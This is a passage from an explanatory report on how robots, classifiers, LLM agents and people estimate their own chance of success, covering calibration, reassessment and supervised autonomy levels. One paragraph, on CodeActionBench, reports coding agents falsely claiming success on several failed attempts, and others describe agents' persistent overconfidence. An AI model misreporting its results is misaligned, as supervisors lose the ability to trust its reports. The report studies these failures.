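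Two experiments compared planners directly, without the predictions, varying how many moves ahead each one searched. On a network with 13 intersections, planners that searched six or more moves ahead did about as well as the trusted one, which searched nine. Planners that searched only one to three moves ahead did much worse. On a network with 45 intersections, the trusted planner searched 25 moves ahead, and only the planners that searched 22 and 28 moves matched it. Searching ten moves ahead was more than adequate on the small network but very poor on the large one, so a planner's good record on small networks would be a bad reason to send the truck into a large one.

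On the large network, the planner that looked one move ahead went against the trend, scoring 0.83 and doing better than planners that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that those planners searched far enough to detect the danger from the gang but not far enough to find a way round it, so the truck hesitated and lost points at every step. Deeper search does not always produce a better plan, which is a reason to measure solver quality instead of inferring it from search depth.

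### Model quality, alignment and past experience

To measure model quality, the truck would log its states, actions and rewards during each delivery. A statistical test would then estimate how probable such a log is if the model is right. Established tests exist for simple models with explicit probabilities. Tests are harder to devise when the model is a simulator or a neural network. The truck also has no log to test before its first delivery in a new town.

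Alignment quality has two parts. One is whether the rewards rank outcomes as the operator would, which researchers could estimate with existing methods for inferring preferences from behaviour. The other is whether the model includes everything that matters to the operator. If the operator wants doughnuts delivered intact but the model has no variable for damage, a plan can score perfectly and still deliver damaged doughnuts. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that measures such omissions.

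Past experience covers what the robot and others like it have learned from real attempts. Suppose high fuel prices lead the gang to stop chasing trucks and ambush them at junctions that are hard to escape. The truck's model does not include ambushes, but the delivery company's records may show more captures at those junctions. The past-experience score would fall there and could override scores that rely on the model. Israelsen and colleagues describe how this factor should behave but give no formula for it.

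They also leave open how to combine the five scores. One suggestion is to report all five side by side, and another is to report only the worst. The worst score is enough to decide whether to send the truck, but the full set would also show the operator whether to wait for more computing, correct the model or choose another route.

### Reassessing after a surprise

A robot's assessment before departure goes out of date if debris then falls on its route. The robot could repeat all its simulations at every step, but this may take more computing power than it can spare. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), a DARPA-funded paper, presents a method that repeats the assessment only when the robot's observations do not match its predictions.

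Conlon and colleagues measure the fit with a surprise index, which is the total probability of all the observations that had a lower probability under the model than the actual one. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the number of craters in view at one step: 50% for none, 30% for one, 13% for two, 5% for three and 2% for four. If the robot sees two craters, the index is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. If it sees three, the index is 0.02. They set the trigger at 0.05, so three craters would lead to a new assessment and two would not.

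Before setting out, the robot simulates the task, stores its predictions for every step and calculates how confident it is of reaching each possible destination. At each step, it calculates an index of how well what it sees matches the stored prediction. If the index is below a set threshold, the robot runs new simulations from its current position, replaces the old predictions and reports its new confidence. In the crater example, the index would still fall below the threshold on 7% of checks even if the model were correct, but a false alarm uses only some computing time. The robot also runs new simulations when conditions are better than predicted, such as when the road is clear where the model predicted many craters.

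Conlon and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world of 50 by 50 squares. A robot had to deliver cargo to any of three destinations. Driving over too many craters broke it, and dust made its movements erratic. It could see obstacles up to ten squares away, but it had trained in an empty world and never learned to avoid them. It could protect itself only by choosing a safer destination.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing a destination, with 100 deliveries each. One robot picked a destination at random. Another assessed all three destinations at the start and headed for the one it was most confident about. The third did the same but reassessed after surprises and could change destination on the way.

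When the obstacles stayed where the map showed them, both robots that assessed their chances made significantly more deliveries than the random one, with no difference between the two. In another set, the researchers moved the obstacles at step 10 without updating the robot's map. The robot that reassessed then made significantly more deliveries than both the random one and the one that assessed only once (p ≤ 0.0001 for each comparison). The benefit of reassessing therefore came from responding to change.

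A further test used a single destination and two conditions. In one, obstacles appeared at step 10 and disappeared at step 30. In the other, obstacles were present at the start and disappeared at step 10, and new ones appeared at step 30. At the start and after each change, the robot was more confident in the condition with the easier route. These results show that its confidence moved in the right direction, but not that it was calibrated.

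### Planning with the operator's help

The methods described so far give an operator a number and leave the decision to them. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) includes the operator's help in the robot's plan. The robot chooses each action together with one of four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the person does | Feedback the robot can receive |
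|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Carries out the action or controls the robot | None |
| 1: verified | Decides beforehand whether the robot may act | Approval or disapproval |
| 2: supervised | Watches and can take over | An override, or no signal |
| 3: unsupervised | Nothing | None |

The planner needs predictions about the person as well as the world. At level 1, it predicts that the robot will act if the person approves and otherwise stay where it is. At level 2, it predicts that the action will run its normal course unless the person takes over, in which case the person decides where the robot ends up. The robot learns the probability of each response from earlier responses. It then looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, which includes the cost of the action, the cost of operating at a given level, and the cost to the person.

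A separate autonomy profile lists which levels the robot may use for each action in each situation. Designers can make it stricter near pedestrians than on an empty path. The robot can't expand the list by itself. If it expects a forbidden level to be more efficient, it has to ask a person for permission to try it. Basich and colleagues call this rule gated exploration.

A robot facing a closed door on a university campus is an example of how the parts work together. The robot can see whether a door is blue, green or red, but the colours mean different things in different buildings, and at first it doesn't know which doors it may open. The profile allows only levels 0 and 1.

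In this example with invented numbers, opening the door takes 1 unit of effort, whoever does it. Coming to the door takes the person 5 more units, and answering a request takes them 2. Having the person open the door therefore takes 6 units. Asking first takes 3 if the person approves and 8 if they refuse and have to come to the door. If the chance of approval is p, asking takes 3p + 8(1 − p), or 8 − 5p, units on average, which is less than 6 when p is above 40%.

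The robot initially estimates a 50% chance of approval, so asking has an expected cost of 5.5, and the robot asks. Suppose the person approves the first ten requests at green doors in one building and refuses the first ten at red doors. If the robot began by treating every approval rate as equally plausible, its estimates are now 11/12 for green and 1/12 for red. The expected cost of asking is then about 3.4 at a green door and 7.6 at a red one, so at red doors the robot stops asking and calls the person straight away. At green doors it can request permission to work under supervision, and later alone, at a cost of 1 unit per door. Once it works alone, it gets no more feedback about those doors because nobody is watching.

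Basich and colleagues define competence as the most efficient level of autonomy the robot could choose if it knew exactly how the person would respond. Competence therefore depends on both the robot and the person, and it differs from the probability that the robot will succeed at a task such as opening a door. A robot that could open every door would have low competence in this sense if its supervisor believed it couldn't and refused every request to try.

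They prove that the robot will eventually settle on the lowest-cost level in every situation if it keeps encountering all of them, the person's responses follow a stable pattern, and the person is willing to permit each level on the way to the lowest-cost one. The proof does not show how long this takes, so they ran three simulated experiments.

In the first experiment, a campus robot made the same delivery repeatedly. At first, it requested approval for 46% of its actions and took 42% unsupervised. By the 150th delivery, it took 87.5% unsupervised and left the rest to the person. It then chose the optimal level of autonomy in almost all the situations it could still encounter on its route, and in about 90% of all situations on campus. In the second experiment, destinations varied, and the robot took about 450 deliveries to approach 100% across the whole campus. The robot needed about 275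 pieces of feedback in the first experiment and 375 in the second, mostly in the early deliveries.

In the third experiment, a self-driving car was stuck behind an obstacle on a road with one lane in each direction and had to enter the oncoming lane to pass. It could ask for approval before entering, but once in the lane it could not stop and wait for an answer, so the profile allowed only supervised driving or human control. The car chose the optimal level of autonomy in almost 90% of situations after fewer than 60 pieces of feedback, and by the end it passed the obstacle entirely unsupervised.

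These percentages measure how well the car learned to predict when a simulated person would approve or intervene, not how often it had accidents. If the person approves a dangerous manoeuvre, a car that learns to do it unsupervised counts as a success. The car needed little feedback, which is encouraging for supervisors' workload, but this does not establish that it can pass safely on its own.

### Learning what the person is looking at

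Feedback can look random when the person uses information that the robot doesn't record. Suppose a robot can push doors open but can't pull them, and it records only whether a door is closed. If half the doors need pushing and half need pulling, the person will approve half of the robot's plans to open a door and refuse the rest. An estimate of 50% for every door is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the doors the robot can open from those it can't. The same problem occurs when a model gives the same estimate for clear and blurred images.

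Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, gave the robot a way to fix this problem. When feedback in a situation is still unpredictable after at least 30 encounters, a program searches the sensor data that the robot records but does not use. It selects the feature most closely correlated with the person's responses, retrains the feedback model with that feature on three quarters of the data, and keeps the feature only if predictions improve on the remaining quarter.

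The test used another simulated campus, where the simulated person considered visibility at crossings and the size and type of doors. The robot started with none of these features. Door colour was a deliberate distraction because it correlated perfectly with door size in one building. The simulated person responded randomly 5% of the time.

When destinations varied, the robot that could add features eventually chose the optimal level almost everywhere, while the standard version improved by only a few percentage points. On a single repeated delivery, the standard version chose the optimal level in fewer than 40% of the situations it had visited. That was more than 40 percentage points behind the other robot, even though the standard version had received over 100 more pieces of feedback. The robot that could add features still did not learn about visibility on this route, because it used only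 one crossing and the visibility there never varied. It also could not have learned from a feature that no sensor recorded.

### When the model of the world is wrong

Suppose a truck's model gives it a 99% chance of getting through each step safely, but on today's wet roads the real chance is 95%. A delivery takes 20 steps and fails if the truck skids on any of them. The model predicts that 0.99^20, or 82%, of deliveries will succeed, while the true rate is 0.95^20, or 36%. With 10,000 simulated deliveries, the sampling error is less than one percentage point. More simulations would shrink that error, but the estimate would still be about 46 points too high. The 3/n rule for failure-free trials doesn't help either, because simulated deliveries are not trials on the real road.

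Outcome assessment cannot reveal this error because it relies on the same simulations. Solver quality cannot reveal it either, because the trusted planner uses the same model. Both planners' predicted rewards are therefore too high, and the score can stay close to 1.

The model-quality factor is designed to catch the problem, but it needs results from real deliveries. If the truck completes only four of its first ten, the model is almost certainly wrong, because a truck with a true success rate of 82% would do that badly less than 1% of the time, but by then six deliveries have failed. The truck could detect the problem sooner if it logged small wheel slips that do not end a delivery. Records from other trucks on wet roads could give a warning before the first attempt, which is the strongest argument for developing the past-experience factor.

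Event-triggered reassessment helps when the error is in something the robot can see and correct. In the delivery experiment by Conlon and colleagues, the robot's model of its own movement was identical to the simulated world's, and only its map of obstacles was out of date. When the robot saw the new obstacles, it corrected the map, so its next simulations were better. On the wet road, a wheel slip could set off the trigger if the robot monitored slips, but the new simulations would still use the 99% figure unless a further step changed the model's probabilities. The method would also miss changes in any variable the robot does not monitor. Israelsen and colleagues accept this limit for their whole framework, noting that a robot can at best detect what its designers built it to look for.

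Competence-aware systems have an advantage here because the person's responses come from outside the robot's model. A supervisor who sees water on the road can refuse permission. This protection disappears at level 3, and it depends on the supervisor knowing what the robot can't do. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich and colleagues assume that the supervisor knows this and that the robot's model is "sufficiently correct" wherever the robot may act on its own. Their method for adding features improves the robot's predictions about the person but doesn't change its predictions about the road.

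The experiments described above were all simulated, so the researchers controlled how much the robot's model differed from the world. With a physical robot, some of those differences are outside their control. Israelsen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir that used self-assessment on robot hardware, where human supervisors could see the physical consequences of success and failure.

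Israelsen and colleagues recommend testing a robot's estimates by calculating the Brier score from its stated probabilities and the outcomes of its attempts. A few successful demonstrations in the field would reveal little about the estimates' accuracy, since even a perfectly calibrated robot that states an 80% chance of success before each of 50 attempts could easily succeed on about 69% to 91% of them.

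## Predicting the errors of classifiers and language-model agents

A robot with a model of its surroundings can simulate a plan and count the failures. A classifier reading a mammogram has nothing to simulate, but its chance of error on that image can instead be estimated from the classifier's own probability, disagreement among several models, how unusual the image is, or a second model trained on the classifier's past mistakes. All four methods also apply to language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running commands and reading the results, but agents are harder to predict.

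### The classifier's own probability

Most classifiers give each possible label a probability. If a classifier reports a tumour with 95% probability, the simplest estimate of its chance of being right is 95%. Neural networks often produce probabilities that are too high, so analysts recalibrate them using labelled cases that the network did not train on.

Platt scaling, a common calibration method, converts each probability p to its log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), multiplies the result by a number a, adds a number b and converts back to a probability. The analyst chooses the a and b that make the known answers most probable. If a is 0.5 and b is 0, for example, the log odds of a 95% probability are halved from 2.94 to 1.47, which converts back to 81%. A probability of 60% becomes 55%.

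Recalibration can't improve discrimination when a is positive, because the cases stay in the same order. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, report an extreme example. They recalibrated the probabilities that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, an open model from 2023, assigned to the words of its own output on Python tasks. The average gap between the estimates and the observed success rates was only 0.002, but discrimination was 0.52, barely better than chance. The model solved 36% of the tasks, and an estimate of 36% for every task would have done about as well.

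The correction also depends on the cases the analyst used to fit it. If the clinic starts to receive blurrier images, the same a and b may again give probabilities that are too high.

### Disagreement among models or samples

An analyst can give the same case to several models, or to one model several times with randomness in its output, and measure how many of the answers match. When the answers are free text, a program first has to group those that mean the same thing. If nine of ten answers give the same diagnosis, the agreement is 90%. The analyst still needs past outcomes to learn how often a diagnosis with 90% agreement is right.

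Using agreement between models to predict errors fails when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose three classifiers label images as tumour or no tumour, and each misreads 10% of them. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about 0.14% of the time. Now suppose each still misreads 10% of images, but 5% of images mislead all three, and their errors on the rest are independent. A unanimous answer is then wrong 5.8% of the time, more than 40 times as often. Repeated samples from one model are especially likely to share errors because they all come from the same training.

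Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, looked for shared errors in leading models from six companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The models answered 41 questions about a large folder of invented financial documents. They tended to get the same questions right, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.43 under the original scoring and 0.21 after a provisional rescoring. The size of the correlation is uncertain because there were few questions and the result depended heavily on the scoring, but neither figure is consistent with independent errors.

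### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier is more likely to fail on an image unlike any it was trained on. A program can score how unfamiliar an image is by taking the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer and measuring how far this list is from those of the nearest training images. The analyst sets a threshold, such as the score that only 5% of ordinary images exceed, and sends every image that scores above it to a person.

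A case's difficulty does not always match its unfamiliarity. An image from a new scanner may differ greatly from the training images but be easy to read. A small tumour in dense tissue may resemble hundreds of training images that were just as difficult, so a detector of unfamiliar cases will not flag it.

False alarms are another problem. If 1% of images are truly unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the others, only about 15% of the flagged images will be unfamiliar. Converting the detector's score into a probability of error also requires outcomes for unfamiliar cases, which are scarce by definition. With language models, outside analysts often can't compare inputs with the training data, because developers rarely release it.

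### A second model that predicts failures

An analyst with a record of a model's successes and failures can train a second model to predict new ones. The assessors that Zhou and colleagues trained on demand levels do this using only the question. Other failure predictors use what happens inside the first model.

Mammen and colleagues had three small open models from 2023 and 2024 do tasks in Bash, SQL and Python, with up to ten turns per task. They recorded the model's final-layer activations at the end of each action, averaged them over the attempt, and compressed the average to 64 numbers. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from these numbers whether the attempt had succeeded. Its discrimination ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the nine combinations of model and task type, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the recalibrated word probabilities.

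This predictor needs a finished attempt, so it can help someone decide whether to accept the work but not whether to delegate it. It also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies do not usually give to customers.

Like Zhou and colleagues' assessors, these predictors may do worse on kinds of cases missing from their training data. Mammen and colleagues trained and tested each predictor on tasks from the same benchmark, so their results do not show how well the predictors would work on other benchmarks.

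### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, instead of estimating the chance that a single answer is right.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes three skin conditions, and an analyst has 99 cases with known diagnoses that the classifier did not train on. For each case, the analyst calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. The analyst then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the 90th score is 0.7, the set of possible diagnoses for a new patient includes every condition with a probability of at least 30%. A patient whose probabilities are 85%, 10% and 5% gets a set with one condition, and a patient with 48%, 42% and 10% gets a set with two.

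The guarantee follows from the ranking of the scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the original 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest of the original scores, in which case the set contains the correct condition. The argument works for any classifier, though a poor one will produce larger sets.

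The 90% is an average over cases. If 90% of images are clear and 10% are blurred, the sets could contain the right answer for 97% of clear images and only 27% of blurred ones, since 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 27 = 90. The 90% figure would badly mislead a doctor looking at a blurred image.

The average can also be misleading when a router leaves cases with single-label sets to the classifier. Suppose the only labels are "tumour" and "no tumour", and 40% of images get a set containing both. Those sets are always right because they include every possible label. The overall figure can then be 90% even if only 83% of the single-label sets are right, and those are the cases left to the classifier.

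An analyst with enough cases can set separate thresholds for clear and blurred images, which gives a 90% guarantee for each group, though the figure is still an average over the cases in that group. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% for every individual case and keep its prediction sets small enough to be useful.

### Why agents are harder to predict

A classifier gives one answer, which an analyst can compare with a known label. An agent repairing software may run dozens of commands, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If a task has 50 independent steps that must all succeed, and each has a 99% chance of success, the agent will complete 0.99^50, or about 61%, of such tasks. A small error in the estimate for each step therefore greatly changes the predicted completion rate. At 98% per step, the agent would complete only about 36%.

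However, the steps are probably not independent. An agent can notice that a command has failed and try another, so a mistake at one step need not ruin the task. Mistakes can also cluster, because an agent that misunderstands the instructions will keep making errors. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in ten, and makes errors on 10% of the steps in those tasks and none in the others. Its average accuracy is still 99% per step, but it completes about 90% of its tasks instead of the 61% expected if errors were independent.

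*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found signs of such clusters in three models working in a computer terminal. When a language model classified the failures, repeated steps were among the most common problems. The study did not test independence directly.

METR's measurements of Claude Opus 4.5 don't fit a constant, independent risk of failure at each step either. Under that assumption, the model's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. One likely reason is that some short tasks are hard for the model and some long ones are easy, so the number of steps alone predicts success poorly.

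An agent can pass nearly every check on parts of a task and still often fail the task as a whole. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) gave nine coding agents 47 game-development tasks. On average, the agents passed 97.7% to 99.6% of the checks on their source code, but they met every requirement on only 14.9% to 55.3% of the tasks. The best result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The tasks also had requirements other than the source-code checks, so the gap is not only due to small failure rates compounding across those checks.

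The same agent may also succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. The value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. When it is 0, the best possible forecast from the task description is a 50% chance of success.

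It can be hard to tell whether an agent has succeeded. Suvarna and colleagues collected 32 attempts at each of 100 terminal tasks by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and asked other models to pick the attempt most likely to have passed. Picking at random would find a successful attempt on 42% of tasks, and a perfect judge would find one on 85%. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model from 2026, found one on 65%.

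Agents also make false claims about their own results. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote code to make a robot handle objects and then reported whether they had succeeded. Astra falsely claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts, and two set-ups based on Anthropic's Opus did so in 13 of 38 and 11 of 41. Some attempts ran out of budget before the agent reported, so the rate among failed attempts that ended in a report may be higher.

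### Asking agents to forecast their own success

The easiest way to get an estimate from an agent is to ask for one. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) reports three experiments with Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiments measured discrimination and overconfidence (the average forecast minus the actual success rate).

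In the first experiment, the models forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning because a model could use it to solve a task before giving its forecast. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling these tasks apart, while the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

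The second experiment tested whether experience of failure changes a model's decisions. Each model received nine contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. Correct code earned $1 and incorrect code cost $1. The model could see its earlier contracts and their results. Half the contracts were for tasks it could do, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average.

Across 512 such sequences, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned by the fifth contract to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and still earned about nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. But discrimination improved only slightly for most models, and all of them still forecast success on more than half the contracts.

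A model can earn more without better discrimination if it becomes more selective. Suppose it forecasts a 90% chance of success on one group of tasks, of which it can do 60%, and a 70% chance on an equally large group, of which it can do 40%. If it accepts every task, it breaks even. If it accepts only the tasks with a 90% forecast, it earns 20 cents per contract, although its forecasts are no better.

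Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the forecasts caused most of the losses. A supervisor with a record of past results could therefore avoid much of this loss by recalibrating the forecasts. The gain may be smaller in practice, because real work includes more borderline cases than the experiment, in which most contracts were for tasks that either all the tested models could do or none could.

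In the third experiment, ten models tried to fix 499 faults in real software, using up to 70 tool calls per fault and forecasting their chance of success after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they failed. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after finishing than after the first call. Models that reasoned step by step did no better than the others.

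### Forecasts before an attempt and reviews after it

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., February 2026) compared forecasts with reviews of finished work. Three models attempted 100 software tasks that typically required changes to several files. Separate agents running the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the estimating agent could read the code but not run or change it. After the attempt, it could also read the proposed solution. In another version of the review, the researchers told it to look for bugs.

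In the table, the first figure in each of the last three columns is overconfidence in percentage points, and the second is discrimination.

| Model | Actual success | Before the attempt | Ordinary review | Search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 / 0.62 | 39 / 0.58 | 26 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 / 0.53 | 55 / 0.51 | 40 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 / 0.64 | 34 / 0.55 | 20 / 0.64 |

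Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but its estimated chance of success averaged 77% in its ordinary reviews and 99% in its forecasts before the attempt. With an average that high, the forecasts could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks.

For all three models, forecasts distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did, even though the reviewers had more information. With only 100 tasks, however, none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent forecast a 45% chance of success because the task depended on a setting whose exact name it could not look up. After seeing a tidy solution, the reviewing agent gave 82%, but the solution failed. Barkan and colleagues found that some models distinguished successes from failures better at the end than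 at the start, so the advantage of early forecasts is not established.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by almost the same amount, so it did not help separate them. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews reduced the average calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. For the other two models, the bug search lowered the estimates more for bad solutions than for good ones, which would make them easier to tell apart, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

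The agent's estimates during the attempt were no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through. It fell almost as much on attempts that failed as on those that succeeded, so a supervisor who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped many attempts that were going to succeed.

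Combining the forecasts would not have solved the problem. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the attempt about whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Results from newer models

Models released since spring 2026 are still overconfident, though by very different amounts. On the 100 terminal tasks used by Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 solved 73%, while its forecasts of success averaged about 86%. Tmax-9B, a small model, solved 55% and forecast about 77%, while Qwen3.5-9B solved 42% and forecast about 80%. The forecasts varied much less than the results. On one task from a harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A router that relied on these forecasts could not have identified GLM-5.2 as the better choice.

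GLM-5.2 was the best forecaster of the three, with a Brier score of 0.21 on the 100 tasks. Predicting its average success rate of 73% for every task would have been more accurate, with a score of about 0.20 or lower.

Forecasts can be much worse on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Removing those already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's forecasts averaged 62%, but it settled only nine (10%) over about three weeks. The researchers checked those results with a formal proof system, although some of the proofs assume certain geometric facts.

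The way the model chose the problems probably widened this gap. A model that picks tasks it predicts it will solve will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated. The same effect is likely when a manager lets agents choose their own tasks.

The forecasts still contained useful information. Discrimination was 0.71, and the model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75% and 5 of the other 70. These figures are uncertain because there were only nine successes, but they suggest that a mathematician could use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first while ignoring the stated probabilities.

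Sánchez also asked models how confident they were after they had answered the questions about financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence averaged about 94% for answers in the same range. Of those answers, 95% were right when it had only the relevant documents, and 89% were right when it had to find those documents in the full folder.

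Models can do considerably better on single questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, answered 76% of questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103. An estimate of 76% for every question would have scored 0.18. The one person who took the same test scored 0.105. The models and questions differ from those in the agent studies, but the result suggests that a model's calibration on questions should not be taken as evidence that it can forecast longer tasks.

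### Training an agent to predict the outcome

Training can make an agent's estimates of its own chance of success more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to state its confidence at every step of a task. Part of the reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. On average, this part is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average, while stating 80% earns 0.54.

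On recorded attempts at simulated household tasks, training raised discrimination from 0.52 to 0.68, but a simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output scored 0.79. The longer an attempt has run, the more likely it is to fail, so an estimate can appear to discriminate well just by falling as the attempt goes on.

Hathidara therefore also trained the agent on live household tasks and analysed its first few steps separately. Training reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 and improved early discrimination by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward. Most of the improvement came from the agent recognising which tasks it was likely to fail. The agent was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A router could use such estimates to decide which tasks to give the agent, but they would be less useful to a supervisor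 deciding whether to stop an attempt under way.

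## Predicting when a person will be wrong

A language model can attempt the same task 32 times from the same starting point, but a person remembers the case after the first attempt. People also tire, and their working conditions change from shift to shift. A competence model for a person can use their past mistakes, their working conditions and signs of their current state. For example, a radiologist's record may show that she tends to miss tumours in dense tissue. A rushed clinic makes errors more likely for everyone in it. A camera may show that her eyelids are drooping. In P(correct | m, x, c, t), these three kinds of evidence concern the member m, the conditions c and the time t, respectively.

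### Personal confusion matrices

A confusion matrix counts how often a person gives each answer for each correct answer. Suppose two radiologists, Anna and Ben, have each read 100 images with a tumour and 100 without.

| Truth | Anna says "tumour" | Anna says "clear" | Ben says "tumour" | Ben says "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 80 | 20 | 95 | 5 |
| No tumour | 5 | 95 | 20 | 80 |

Both are right on 175 of 200 images, or 87.5%, but most of Anna's errors are missed tumours and most of Ben's are false alarms. The rows still apply in a clinic where tumours are rarer, provided the readers behave the same way there, but the chance that a particular call is right changes. If one woman in 100 has a tumour, only 14% of Anna's "tumour" calls will be right, because her false alarms will outnumber the tumours she finds.

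Based on the matrix alone, Anna has a 20% chance of missing any given tumour. A classifier can add information about the image. If its calibrated probability of a tumour is p, then before Anna looks at the image, her chance of error is 0.20p + 0.05(1 − p). At p = 30%, this is 9.5% for Anna and 15.5% for Ben. At p = 90%, it is 18.5% for Anna and 6.5% for Ben.

After the person has answered, the same numbers give the probability of each possible truth. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, use the formula

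P(truth is j | person says i) = φ_ij m_j / Σ_k φ_ik m_k

where φ_ij is the share of cases of type j that the person labels i, and m_j is the classifier's calibrated probability of j. If the classifier gives a 30% chance of a tumour and Anna says "tumour", the result is (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70), or 87%. The same call from Ben gives only 67%, because he raises more false alarms. If Anna says "clear" on an image that the classifier puts at 90%, the chance of a tumour is still 65%, so she has probably missed one.

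Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs that people recruited online had sorted into 10 or 16 categories. On the 10-category set, the error rate was 4.62% for people, 6.10% for one classifier and 2.85% for the combination. On the 16-category set, which used distorted images, the error rate was 9.99% for people, 11.1% for a classifier and 6.62% for the combination. In both cases, adding the classifier reduced errors even though it was less accurate than the people.

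The gain depended on the classifier's probabilities as well as its answers. When the researchers replaced those probabilities with a confusion matrix for the classifier, the combination did not beat the better partner on the 10-category set. They also made the probabilities more or less extreme without changing the classifier's answers. Overconfident probabilities moved the combination's error rate towards the classifier's, and underconfident ones moved it towards the person's.

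Ten labelled images were enough to make the combination of person and classifier better than either alone. But a confusion matrix for 10 categories has 100 cells, and ten images can add to at most ten of them. The method fills the rest from a starting assumption that people are usually right. With so few images, the gain must come mostly from that assumption and the classifier's probabilities, rather than from knowledge of which categories the person confuses. The "person" in these experiments was also a composite, whose label for each image was picked at random from many people's answers. The results therefore support combining human and machine labels, but they do not test whether an individual's error pattern is stable enough to learn.

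The formula also assumes that, once the truth is known, the person's answer and the classifier's probabilities are independent. Kerrigan and colleagues found only weak dependence in their two datasets, but in a clinic, blurred images could mislead both the person and the classifier. Suppose Anna misses 4% of clearly imaged tumours and 36% of blurred ones, or 20% overall if half are blurred. Suppose also that every tumour the classifier rates at 30% probability is blurred. When Anna reports no tumour in such an image, the chance that she has missed one is 14%, while the formula gives 8%.

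### Departures from an expert's usual decisions

Building a confusion matrix requires the correct answers to past cases, which can take years to emerge in medicine and may never emerge in military surveillance. In policy capturing, which works without these answers, a program records the features of each case and the expert's decision, then learns a rule that reproduces the decisions. If the expert later decides differently from the rule, the program warns of a possible lapse.

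Cognitive Shadow, a system developed by the defence and aerospace company Thales, can show its recommendation before the person decides, or only if the person's decision differs from it. Canada's defence research agency was considering the system in February 2026, according to Dalhousie University's *Building the human‑AI teams that will defend Canada’s sovereignty together* (2026).

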